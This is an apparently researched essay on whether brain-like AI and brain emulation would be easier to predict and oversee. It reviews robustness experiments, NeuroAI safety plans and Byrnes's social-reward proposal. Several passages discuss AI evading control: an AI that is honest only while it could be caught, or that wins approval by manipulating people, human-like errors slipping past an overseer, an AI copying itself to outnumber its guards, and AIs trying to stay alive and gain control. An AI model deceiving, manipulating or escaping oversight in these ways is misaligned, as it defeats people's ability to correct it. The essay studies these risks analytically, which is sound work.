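| 2 | 72 | 74% | 0 |
| 8 | 78 | 86% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 80 | 90% | 0.62 |

In this example, an agreement of 74% is no evidence that the network resembles the person. The bottom row shows the highest value possible here, because the network makes ten errors that the person doesn't. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied this measure to people and networks that classified 160 line drawings. Networks that scored better on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did not make more human-like errors on the drawings.

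### Copying early vision

In their 2020 experiment, Dapello and his co-authors replaced the first stage of a standard network with a fixed model of the brain area V1 and trained the remaining layers in the usual way. The model contained filters for edges of various widths and orientations, with settings based on measurements of real neurons. It also added random noise, because a real neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same input.

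They compared the result with the standard network and with two networks that other researchers had trained to be robust. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network classified correctly. The corrupted pictures had visible faults such as blur, noise or fog.

| Network | Adversarial | Corrupted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Trained on adversarial images | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
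| Trained on noisy and restyled images | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| With the V1 model | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

The V1 model tripled accuracy on adversarial images but lowered it by about four percentage points on ordinary ones. It did almost as well as training on adversarial images, which takes much more computation. It barely helped on corrupted images.

It's less clear that the network's likeness to V1 made it more robust. Without its random noise, the network lost 30.6 of the 34.7 points it had gained on adversarial images, yet the versions with and without noise predicted real V1 neurons about equally well. The version with noise was therefore far more robust, though by that measure the two were about equally brain-like. But adding the same noise to a standard network produced less than half of the total improvement, so the filters and the noise seem to work better together.

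Later work casts more doubt on the need to copy the monkey brain closely. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the V1 model gives fairly weak protection against attacks of the strength researchers commonly use. Replacing it with a general-purpose mathematical filter and plain random noise made networks considerably more robust, at least on small pictures. The exact settings of the V1 filters may matter more for robustness to visible image corruption. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) found that this robustness fell by a relative 8.72% when the settings no longer followed those of real neurons.

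### Training on brain recordings

Researchers can also leave a network's architecture alone and train its representations to match a brain's. The network then has two goals, to name objects correctly and to treat as similar the pictures that produce similar activity in the brain. Federer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, combined the goals like this:

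cost = λ × (mismatch with the brain) + (errors in naming objects)

Federer and colleagues trained networks both to name objects and to match recordings from 392 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of three monkeys. Training minimised a total loss, in which λ set the weight given to the brain data. With a small weight, these networks recognised objects slightly better than networks trained only to name them, but performance fell when the weight was too large.

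The researchers then replaced the brain recordings with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and performance also improved. This suggests that the benefit came from regularization, meaning any constraint that discourages a network from memorising quirks of its training pictures. Such a constraint can work without any information about how a brain sees. If regularization explains all the gains from brain data, those gains are not evidence for or against the value of resembling the brain.

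Inferior temporal cortex (IT) may be a better training target than V1, since its activity is more closely tied to an object's identity. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) recorded IT activity in six macaques and trained networks to match it. They checked the match on animals whose recordings they had not used in training. The more closely a network matched IT, the more its pattern of errors resembled that of humans. The networks also became more robust to adversarial attacks.

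The improvements carried over to pictures in a different style but not to kinds of object missing from the brain data. MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain* says in its headline that such a network "sees more like people do". That is fair for objects in the training set, but an overseer who took it as a general description would expect human-like errors on objects where the training made no difference.

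Work with human brain scans gives the best evidence against the regularization explanation. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes separate networks trained to match successive areas of the human ventral stream. A follow-up, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), reports that networks guided by later areas resisted attacks better than those guided by V1. Controls trained on random signals, or on brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not show these gains. Ordinary regularization should have helped the controls too, and it wouldn't explain why guidance from later areas helps more.

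Shao and colleagues then tried to find out what the robust networks had learned. People recognise objects mainly from a middle range of detail, neither very coarse nor very fine. The more a brain-guided network relied on this range, the more robust it was, with a correlation of 0.98. But when the researchers trained networks directly to rely on that range, the networks became less robust. Copying this one feature of human vision did not reproduce the benefit of learning from the whole pattern of brain activity. In the animal studies, researchers could seldom test a correlation this way, and some of the correlations they found might fail such a test too.

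In *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) found that results also depend on the mathematical method used to match a network to a brain. They used three methods to train a small network on macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT together, and tested each version on 19 kinds of image corruption. They compared each version with a network trained without brain data and with one trained on shuffled brain data, in which responses were paired with the wrong pictures.

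| Matching method | Corruptions with a reliable gain over no brain data | Effect of shuffling the brain data |
|---|---|---|
| DCCA | 0 of 19 | much worse |
| VICReg | 4 of 19 | somewhat worse |
| InfoNCE | 1 of 19 | no clear change |

The DCCA row shows why both comparisons are necessary. Real recordings were much better than shuffled ones but no better than no recordings, so the shuffled data must have done harm. A researcher who compared only real and shuffled data would have wrongly concluded that the brain data helped. The VICReg results are more convincing because the real data beat both alternatives for contrast, fog and frost. But the network classified only about 45% of ordinary pictures correctly, so a stronger network might not gain as much.

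### Training on human judgements

Researchers can train a network on people's judgments of how similar pictures are, instead of on brain recordings. The network learns to judge similarity as people do, but not necessarily by the same process as the brain. The largest effort is *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025).

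Researchers began with 4.7 million choices in which 12,340 people picked the odd one out of three pictures. The pictures showed only 1,854 objects, so the researchers adjusted one network to imitate the choices. They used it to pick the odd one out in ten million new sets of three pictures and to estimate how uncertain people would be about each set. They then trained other networks on its answers.

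Standard networks distinguish one class of object from another fairly well but handle broad categories poorly, and the training corrected this. One network had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. After the training, it placed lizards closer to other animals. On odd-one-out questions about broad categories, the networks' agreement with people's majority choice rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. Individual people agreed with one another only 62% of the time. The networks could exceed that figure because the researchers compared them with the majority choice, which individuals often don't share.

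The networks' uncertainty also became more human-like. Before training, it barely correlated with how long people took to answer questions about broad categories (between −0.01 and 0.18). After training, the correlations were about 0.5. An overseer could then roughly guess which comparisons the network would be uncertain about from how long she hesitated over them. However, a network can be less certain where people hesitate and still be poorly calibrated, for example by being too confident overall.

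The retrained networks were also more accurate on unfamiliar pictures. When they learned new categories from a single example of each, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, as if a network had learned "dog" from terriers and then had to recognise poodles. On a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

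Google DeepMind (2025), where several of the researchers work, calls this a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". Better accuracy on unfamiliar pictures gives users some reason to trust the networks. The networks are more intuitive if people can better anticipate what they will do, but these tests didn't measure that. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that people's judgements contain flaws and contradictions and may vary between cultures, so a perfect match might not be desirable.

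### Accuracy and likeness can come apart

In early research, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex better, which raised hopes that improving performance would also make networks more brain-like. But Linsley and colleagues argue in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that networks built for accuracy were becoming poorer models of IT. A follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), makes the broader case. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) report a similar trend for the visual strategies that people use. They also describe a training routine that made networks both more human-like and more accurate, so developers don't necessarily have to choose between the two.

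More robust networks are also not consistently more like the brain. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* found that networks' scores on most standard tests with unfamiliar pictures are a poor guide to how well they predict visual cortex. Robustness to adversarial attacks was the exception, but only for naturalistic pictures. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that robust networks predict V1 better. However, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared the decisions that network and brain representations would support, and found robust networks no closer than others to macaque V4 and IT. Making a network robust may therefore bring it closer to early vision without making its decisions more like a monkey's.

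In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared the decisions of four networks with those of people. Others had made the networks robust by training them on adversarial images, without any brain data. The researchers used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the networks classified differently and with high confidence, for example as a lion and as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories, with ten people judging each of 1,008 pictures.

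Each network matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures it had helped to create. The majority choice of other people matched those individual choices 85% to 87% of the time. The four networks' scores had to average about 50%, because the two networks behind each picture disagreed about its category and a person's choice could match only one of them. A single network could still have scored around 85%, with its rivals well below 50%, if it had sorted pictures as people do.

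A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not used to create the pictures. These networks matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. The study did not test brain-trained networks, which might have done better. Still, the result means that when brain data make a network more robust, researchers have to check separately whether its decisions have become more like people's.

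### Whether capable networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. *MAME*, a study of human and machine vision, quotes their claim that networks with different training are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Pictures and text both reflect the same world, so on this hypothesis capable networks will represent it in similar ways whatever they learned from. This would be convergence in the same sense as the independent evolution of wings. Some cases suggest that it happens, such as the units for number that appear in networks trained only to recognise objects. If brains fit the same pattern, networks should become more brain-like as they become more capable, even if nobody intends it.

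*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two faults in the usual way of measuring similarity between networks. Networks with more units per layer can score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also gain an advantage, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 24-layer networks give 576, so the deeper pair's best match will usually be higher by chance alone. Because larger networks tend to be more capable, both faults can make networks' representations appear to converge as capability increases.

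After correcting for them, Gröger and his co-authors found little evidence that capable networks converge on the same overall arrangement of things, though the networks still agreed about close neighbours. Two networks might both place a spaniel next to a retriever but differ over how far dogs are from fish. This fits what Muttenthaler and colleagues saw in standard networks, which captured relations among dog breeds better than those between broad categories.

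The division between local and overall agreement may not be quite right, though. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons mixed up which things a network treats as related with exactly how far apart it places them. When the paper separates the two, it finds that capable networks converge on which things are related, both locally and overall, but much less on exact distances.

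Some evidence suggests that the agreement between networks extends to brains. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 networks and found that those whose features were more widely shared with other networks better predicted activity in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex (a correlation of 0.74). This doesn't contradict Linsley and colleagues, because the most accurate networks aren't necessarily the ones with the most widely shared features. Shared features would mainly help an overseer understand what a network represents. She couldn't use them to tell what an AI built on those representations would try to do.

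### Whether people can predict these networks

All these experiments compare networks with brains or with people's answers. None tested whether people can predict or supervise a brain-like network better than an ordinary one. More human-like errors should make prediction by simulation easier, but that is still an inference from the similarity.

Human-like errors could also make oversight harder. In the kappa example, suppose the person is the overseer and can tell which ten pictures she is likely to get wrong. If the network's 20 errors are unrelated to hers, about two of them will be among those ten pictures. With a kappa of 0.46, eight will be, so she has a much better idea of where to look. But her own judgement is wrong on these pictures, and if she makes the same mistake as the network, she will approve its answer. Checking all 100 pictures by eye, she could catch 18 of the network's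 errors in the first case but perhaps only 12 in the second. To catch the others, she would need a check that doesn't share her weaknesses, such as a measurement or a very different network.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could train one copy of a network on brain data and another on shuffled data, and match the two for accuracy. People would study the same number of answers from each copy, to keep familiarity equal, then predict each copy's answers to new pictures and say how sure they were. Finally, they would try to find each copy's errors with a limited number of checks. The results would show whether likeness to the brain makes people's predictions more accurate and better calibrated and helps them catch more errors, or only makes them feel that they understand the network.

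## Plans for brain-like AI and brain emulation

The networks trained on brain data copy, at most, how a brain sees. Other researchers hope to copy much more, including whatever makes people plan, want things and care about one another. Nobody has built such an AI, so nobody can yet test how well people would predict its behavior. The claim that similarity to humans makes a mind safer still comes largely from these plans, and the people debating them have been fairly specific about which kind of similarity would help.

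In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes brain-like AI as AI that can do what people do "for the same underlying reasons". He expects developers to leave out whatever parts of the brain they can, which could be a good deal of it. Some people born without a cerebellum, for example, have normal intelligence.

A brain emulation, by contrast, would be a computer copy of one particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them. A language model trained on a woman's diary would be a simulation. It could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory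 or report that it had none.

### The case for brain-like AI

In 2017 David Jilk, Seth Herd and colleagues argued that reasoning from human psychology is appropriate, and even crucial for safety, when an AI imitates the essential computations of human thought, but not for other kinds of AI. This is close to Goldman and Heal's view that simulation works between similar minds. Jilk and his colleagues also suggested that drives to interact with others may be essential for developing human abilities. If so, developers would have to include such drives anyway and could build on them to make the AI friendly.

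*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) offers a much more detailed plan. Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they cope well with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. The paper attributes these qualities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and assesses eight ways of using neuroscience to make AI safer. The table shows five of them, each with a doubt that the paper raises.

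| Route | What researchers would do | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Brain data | Train AI to match recordings from brains | Networks' scores for likeness to the visual brain have hardly risen in six years |
| Virtual animals and people | Train a model to predict brain activity and behavior, then give it a virtual body | Brain data and a body may not steer it towards safe behavior |
| Cognitive architectures | Build AI from separate modules that people can inspect | Existing ones cover narrow tasks, and experts have to build them by hand |
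| Loss and reward functions | Work out which goals guide the brain's learning and give AI similar ones | Quite different goals can fit the same recordings |
| Detailed brain models | Reproduce neurons and their connections | Mapping a human brain with current methods would cost trillions of dollars |

The remaining routes are to copy the brain's sensory systems, to train AI in stages modelled on evolution, and to examine AI's internals with methods from neuroscience.

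Loss and reward functions, which measure how badly or how well a learner is doing, matter most for motives. Mineault and colleagues suggest that an AI with rewards like ours would be less likely to take one aim to extremes, because many human rewards shrink as people satisfy them, as water does once a person is no longer thirsty. An AI with such drives might lose interest in making paperclips long before it used up the planet's resources. However, the roadmap also notes that food never satisfies people completely, and it cites speculation that money works through the same pathways in the brain. Human-like rewards might therefore not limit every aim, since some billionaires still want more money.

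It is also hard to find out what the brain's goals are. In one experiment that the roadmap cites, researchers compared a network trained to predict the next word with one trained to translate German into English. Both predicted brain activity equally well in people listening to English podcasts, although the listeners spoke only English. A good match with brain activity therefore can't show that the network and the brain are learning to do the same thing.

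Mineault and colleagues also do not assume that humans are safe. People wage wars and favor their own groups, so the roadmap recommends copying only selected features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. It also suggests that AI should perhaps have somewhat different values from ours, because two species that want the same things tend to compete for them. But to copy selectively, researchers must know which parts of the brain produce which behavior. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, a short version of the same case in The Transmitter, acknowledges that many of the most relevant aspects of cognition are "poorly characterized", including how people simulate each other's minds to cooperate.

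### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He thinks most superintelligent AIs with maternal instincts wouldn't want to get rid of them, because they wouldn't want us to die.

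The example shows that a strong motive can make a powerful agent serve a helpless one. "Control" is too strong a word, though. A crying baby can get its mother to feed it, but she decides where it lives and whom it meets. Also, evolution gave mothers these instincts, and developers would have to find another way to produce them in AI.

In November 2025 an interviewer asked Hinton whether work on the idea had begun, and he answered, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes one early attempt. In a small simulated world, people get thirsty and ask for water. A "child" network can bring it, or ignore them and earn a reward for a separate task. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it before helping. At first, a "mother" network stops any harmful action the child proposes, and the child learns from the mother's judgements to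 score how acceptable each action is, from 0 to 1. After the mother network is removed, a fixed rule blocks every action that scores below 0.5, unless all the available actions score below 0.5.

The rule has to block bad actions however valuable the task is, not just discount them. If the network multiplied the value it placed on each action by the action's acceptability, a valuable enough task could still outweigh the harm. For example, if helping a thirsty person has a value of 3 and an acceptability of 1, the result is 3. If ignoring her has an acceptability of 0.2, ignoring her gives a higher result once the child's own task is worth more than 15. With these protections, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

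But this world has only 27 kinds of situation, and its designer decided in advance what counts as harm. Balogh did not test a child more capable than its mother, and has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep caring. Hinton hoped that a superintelligence wouldn't want to stop caring. The child network behaves well because a protected rule leaves it no alternative, so the rule is more like a restraint, such as the mesh around an adult chimpanzee, than a maternal instinct.

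*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses two problems that would remain even if developers could make an AI care. The AI might do so much for people that they became passive, as a parent can spoil a child. Caring is also morally neutral in itself. Drug cartels care about their business, and a devoted mother may put her own child's interests far above those of other children.

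### The danger of partial likeness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers AI based loosely on the brain more dangerous than either a brain emulation or an AI built from the ground up. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) explains his reasoning. An AI built from the ground up would be relatively tidy, so its developers could more easily give it their chosen values. An emulation would be messy, but it would have the compassion and other values of the person whose brain it copied. An AI that borrowed only some of the brain's principles could be messy and also lack that compassion.

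Eth draws the relationship between an AI's similarity to a brain and its expected safety as a J-shaped curve. Safety first falls as similarity increases, because the AI gets harder to align with any chosen values. It recovers only when the AI is so similar to a brain that it also has human values, and Eth thinks a full emulation would be the safest of all.

The curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on measurements. The argument also assumes that the alternative to copying the brain is tidy, which isn't true of today's language models. Developers train these models instead of writing out their values, and can't easily check what the training has produced. Brain-like AI might therefore be no messier than the AI people already use. Bostrom's other point, that making an AI somewhat more human doesn't necessarily make it safer, holds up better, because the parts that developers copy may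 not include the ones that produce compassion.

Jilk, the lead author of the 2017 paper, later argued that having human-like abilities could make a system harder to control. According to *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (Jilk, 2021), a system that lacks one of the major human abilities has a blind spot that people can find and use to control it. For example, a mouse walks into a trap because it has no idea what a trap is for. A system with all the major human abilities would have no such blind spot. It could also copy itself quickly, connect directly to machines and think faster on better hardware, so Jilk expects that people wouldn't control it for long.

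This argument is mostly about ability, and Jilk makes no claim about how dangerous an equally capable alien AI would be. Such an AI might have blind spots, but people would have to find them before it outwitted them. A human-like AI might share weaknesses that overseers know from experience, such as believing what is convenient. People do manage to confine other people, who have the same abilities, using walls, guards and superior numbers. Jilk's point about copying is more worrying, because an AI that can copy itself could soon outnumber its guards.

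### Learning and steering

Byrnes has a theory of how an AI could think like a human but want quite different things. It divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts from scratch and learns throughout life. Byrnes estimates that it makes up about 96% of the brain. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends the learning system rewards and other training signals. Genes largely fix how the steering system works.

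Suppose a small child tastes ice cream for the first time. Her steering system sends a reward in response to the sugar and fat. Her learning system learns what tends to come before that reward, such as a van and its jingle, and soon the jingle alone excites her. Some years later she can plan an afternoon around buying ice cream. The steering system doesn't represent vans or afternoons, but she would never have made the plan without its rewards.

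Rewards can also depend on standards that an animal has learned. Mineault and colleagues give the example of songbirds, which memorise a tutor's song and then practise it. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, fire in bursts when the bird sings better than expected and fire less when it sings worse. Money and praise may become rewarding to people in a similar way.

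The reward function of a brain-like AI would be code, and programmers could write it however they liked. If they copied the brain's learning system well but rewarded the AI only for the balance of a bank account, it could learn, as a child does, that people resent being lied to. But this would matter to it only when their resentment affected the balance. An overseer who imagined herself in its place might correctly predict how it would reason about a lie but wrongly expect it to feel guilty.

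Byrnes expects motives of this kind by default. He calls them "radically nonhuman", but says nonhuman motives are not necessarily dangerous. The 2017 suggestion that human abilities may depend on social drives counts against his expectation, because if it is right, an AI without those drives would never become as capable as humans. The existence of highly intelligent people with very little sympathy seems to favour Byrnes, but these people have other social drives and grew up among people who did have sympathy.

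Byrnes's division of the brain has some support among neuroscientists. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by one of them, calls his work a "remarkable synthesis". The roadmap mentions that in recent atlases, most of the genetic variety among the brain's cell types is below the cortex, in regions that probably do much of the steering. That would make sense if evolution had designed the steering system in detail and left the rest to learning. But many evolutionary psychologists believe that genes also build specialised knowledge, for example about emotions, into the parts that Byrnes thinks learn from scratch.

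### Sympathy and approval

If Byrnes is right, developers who want an AI to have human-like motives have to copy the relevant parts of the steering system or find a substitute. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) proposes four social rewards that he thinks explain a good deal of human behavior. These rewards depend on whether someone is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

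| | A friend, or someone you admire | An enemy |
|---|---|---|
| How they feel in general | Sympathy Reward: their happiness is pleasant | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering is pleasant |
| How they feel about you | Approval Reward: their good opinion is pleasant | Provocation Reward: their anger is pleasant |

He would leave the two rewards concerning enemies out of an AI. Sympathy Reward would make it want people to feel good, but a powerful AI with only this motive might strap everybody to tables and keep them on heroin. In people, Approval Reward develops into a wish to follow social norms, respect what others want and be proud of the sort of person they are. It should keep an AI from drugging people against their will, because the AI would take pride in respecting their choices.

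Both rewards require the AI to recognise people and their feelings. Humans seem to be born with rough detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a fellow human. These can fail to respond to people we have learned to dehumanise, and can respond to teddy bears. An AI with a similar fault might be indifferent to human suffering, or use resources to comfort toys instead of helping people. Developers could at least choose whose approval the AI wanted.

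It is also unclear how to get an AI to value honesty itself. If it learns from people's approval, it will probably learn to seem honest, because that is what earns approval. Byrnes therefore prefers a less direct approach, making the AI dislike being confused and enjoy understanding things in the hope that this grows into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He believes his own scruples about honesty developed this way, and he admits that the plan may appeal to him partly because it is familiar. In the same post, he imagines a pessimist calling it a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan".

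Byrnes claims that developers who follow a human template can draw on human experience to anticipate what might go wrong. But that experience includes few people with nothing to fear from anyone else, and none who were much more intelligent than everyone around them.

### Good conduct without equal power

Herd, a co-author of the 2017 paper, no longer thinks its approach is enough to align even a fairly human-like AI. He doubts that such an AI would have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer, as Byrnes's long effort shows. Even with those instincts, people behave well largely because of the societies they live in, and an AI would not live in one. Herd points to genocide and slavery, which he thinks psychopaths could not have carried out alone. Many ordinary people took part, some because they had talked themselves into false beliefs about the victims and others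 because they feared their families would suffer if they objected.

Those ordinary people presumably had both sympathy and a wish for approval. The wish for approval may even have made things worse, since the people whose approval they wanted were taking part too. So an observer who knew a person's instincts but not their surroundings could be badly wrong about what that person would do.

Byrnes worries about a more specific version of this problem, which he presents as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest and helpful partly because they might get caught if they weren't. Suppose someone would gain 10 units of whatever she values by lying, but would lose 1,000 if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 5%, her average loss from exposure is 50, so lying isn't worth it. If she becomes so clever that the chance falls to one in 100,000, the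 average loss is 0.01, and fear of exposure no longer restrains her. Approval Reward might then produce good conduct only among people of roughly equal power. An AI far more powerful than humans could even get their approval by manipulating them into adoring it.

The optimist answers that people also care about living up to their own standards. Some want to be worthy in the eyes of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, whom they can't manipulate. Byrnes says he dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people with an opinion he is sure of. He takes this to mean that pride in being honest motivates him more than fear of exposure does. The optimist gives Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years, as an example of a powerful man who stayed decent.

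None of this is strong evidence. Byrnes has never been in a position where nobody could catch him, and Lee had to win elections and deal with stronger countries. Some dogs leave forbidden food alone only while their owner watches, which shows that good behavior can depend on supervision even in an animal bred to live with us. Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if developers set up the AI correctly, and he has no complete plan for doing this. He thinks human extinction is likely in the scenario he is planning for, in which other safeguards have already failed.

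In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that the creativity and independence that make an agent useful also allow it to deceive and disobey, so people should expect no more of AI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. Its behavior should be acceptable to almost everyone, almost always. This standard works for dogs because a single dog can do only limited damage. But if an AI acts badly in one decision out of a million, and a million copies each make 100 decisions a day, there would be about 100 bad decisions every day. The harm would depend on what people had let the AI control.

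### The state of brain emulation

Nobody would have to design the motives of an emulated kind person, because they would be copied with the rest of her brain. To make an emulation, researchers would have to map the brain's wiring, find out how its neurons behave, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress on these steps in five species as of 2025.

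| Species | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | What models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | About half | Basic behavior in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of adult brains | Tens of thousands | Predict activity behind feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce a few visual and eye-movement functions |
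| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million, or 1% | Proof of concept only |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex | Tiny samples from patients | Proof of concept only |

The human sample is less than a millionth of the brain. The NeuroAI roadmap estimates that a complete human map would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion at the imaging and proofreading costs of a few years ago. It also estimates that new kinds of microscopy could bring this below $1 billion within ten years, if they remove the need for people to correct the tracing by hand. That reduction, by a factor of at least 20,000, would depend heavily on methods that nobody has yet used at that scale.

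Even a complete map of a brain leaves out a lot. In September 2026 Google and the research institute HHMI Janelia presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, and programmers soon had models based on it playing computer games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines several of these demonstrations, reports that most didn't run the full loop from sensing to moving, and states that "we have not uploaded flies." The maker of the one that played the music game Beat Saber said it worked on only one track and made little use of what the fly saw.

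The map shows how many connections one neuron makes with another, but not exactly how strong each connection is or how long a signal takes to cross it. A 2024 model gave all the fly's neurons the same properties and still reproduced some simple behavior. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a related demonstration by Eon Systems, in which about 139,000 simulated neurons made a virtual fly walk and groom itself. That fly could not form memories, because the model had no rules for changing its connections.

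Flies are also an unusually favourable case for emulation. Mineault explains that one fly's brain is wired much like another's, and that the wiring largely determines what the fly does. In the mammalian cortex, much more depends on learning. A human emulation with crude connection strengths might walk and blink convincingly but lack the person's kindness.

### What a person's record would be worth

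Eth argues that emulation would be the safest path, partly because people could choose whom to copy. They would probably prefer somebody intelligent and ethical, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about recognising antisocial tendencies. An overseer could predict the emulation's behavior from decades of the person's past behavior. She could also use simulation with more confidence than for any other kind of AI, because an accurate emulation would start with human architecture, functions, motives and upbringing.

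Anyone who expected an emulation to behave like the original person would first have to know that it was accurate. Long conversations with the person's friends would not prove this, since a language model trained on the person's letters might also convince them. Asking about shared memories that nobody had written down would be a better test, but a copy could have the right memories and the wrong motives. Comparing the emulation's actions with the person's would not be conclusive either. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* compares brain activity to the weather, in which tiny differences soon grow large. Even an excellent emulation might soon differ from the original in its detailed choices, so researchers would have to check whether it kept to the person's general patterns.

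Even if it did, her record would come from a person who lived at human speed, in one body and among other people. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Eth discusses, estimates that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than humans do. At that speed, an emulation would live through about 19 years between weekly meetings with its supervisor. Few employers would trust a reference that old, and the emulation would have spent most of those years away from ordinary human company.

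Copying makes one person's record more valuable at first, because it applies to every copy, but all the copies also share any flaw the record doesn't show. In Hanson's scenario, firms copy whichever emulations are most profitable, and Eth concedes that profitability could matter more than anyone's preference for ethical people. The tame foxes developed traits that nobody had selected for, and the same might happen to emulations selected for profit.

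Owners might also edit emulations to make them work better. Eth expects emulations to refuse changes that would turn them into someone they didn't want to be. But each version would judge the next change by its own values, which earlier changes might already have shifted. As a very crude illustration, if each edit preserved 99% of a person's values, about 37% would remain after 100 edits.

Losing a body could change an emulated person even if nobody edited the emulation. Hormones, hunger and tiredness affect how people behave, and a simulated body might not reproduce them accurately. An overseer couldn't work out the effect of a missing hormone by mental simulation, as with the friend on an unfamiliar drug in Heal's example.

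Overseers could also do things to an emulation that they can't do to a person. They could pause it, record the activity of every simulated neuron, or put 1,000 copies in front of an unguarded safe and count how many opened it. Testing that many copies would reveal much more about rare behavior than observing one human life does, provided the copies didn't suspect a test, but it might also be a terrible thing to do to them. Jilk notes that controlling a system with human-like abilities raises ethical concerns even where it is possible, and these seem especially serious for a copy of somebody who remembers being free.

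Even if emulation is safe in itself, it might not be the best technology to develop first. Bostrom argues that humanity would still have to face the arrival of more powerful AI later, and so would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replies that fast-thinking, ethical emulations could make the later transition safer. Suppose, for illustration, that powerful AI would carry a 30% risk of disaster if it came first, and that the arrival of emulation carries a 5% risk. Developing emulation first would then be better only if it reduced the later risk to below about 26%, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.26 is just under 0.30.

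This calculation leaves out the possibility that work on emulation would lead to AI based loosely on the brain, which Eth and Bostrom both consider the most dangerous kind. Much of the neuroscience needed to copy a brain would also help developers build such AI. Language models have advanced much faster than emulation, so powerful AI may well arrive before anyone can copy a human brain.
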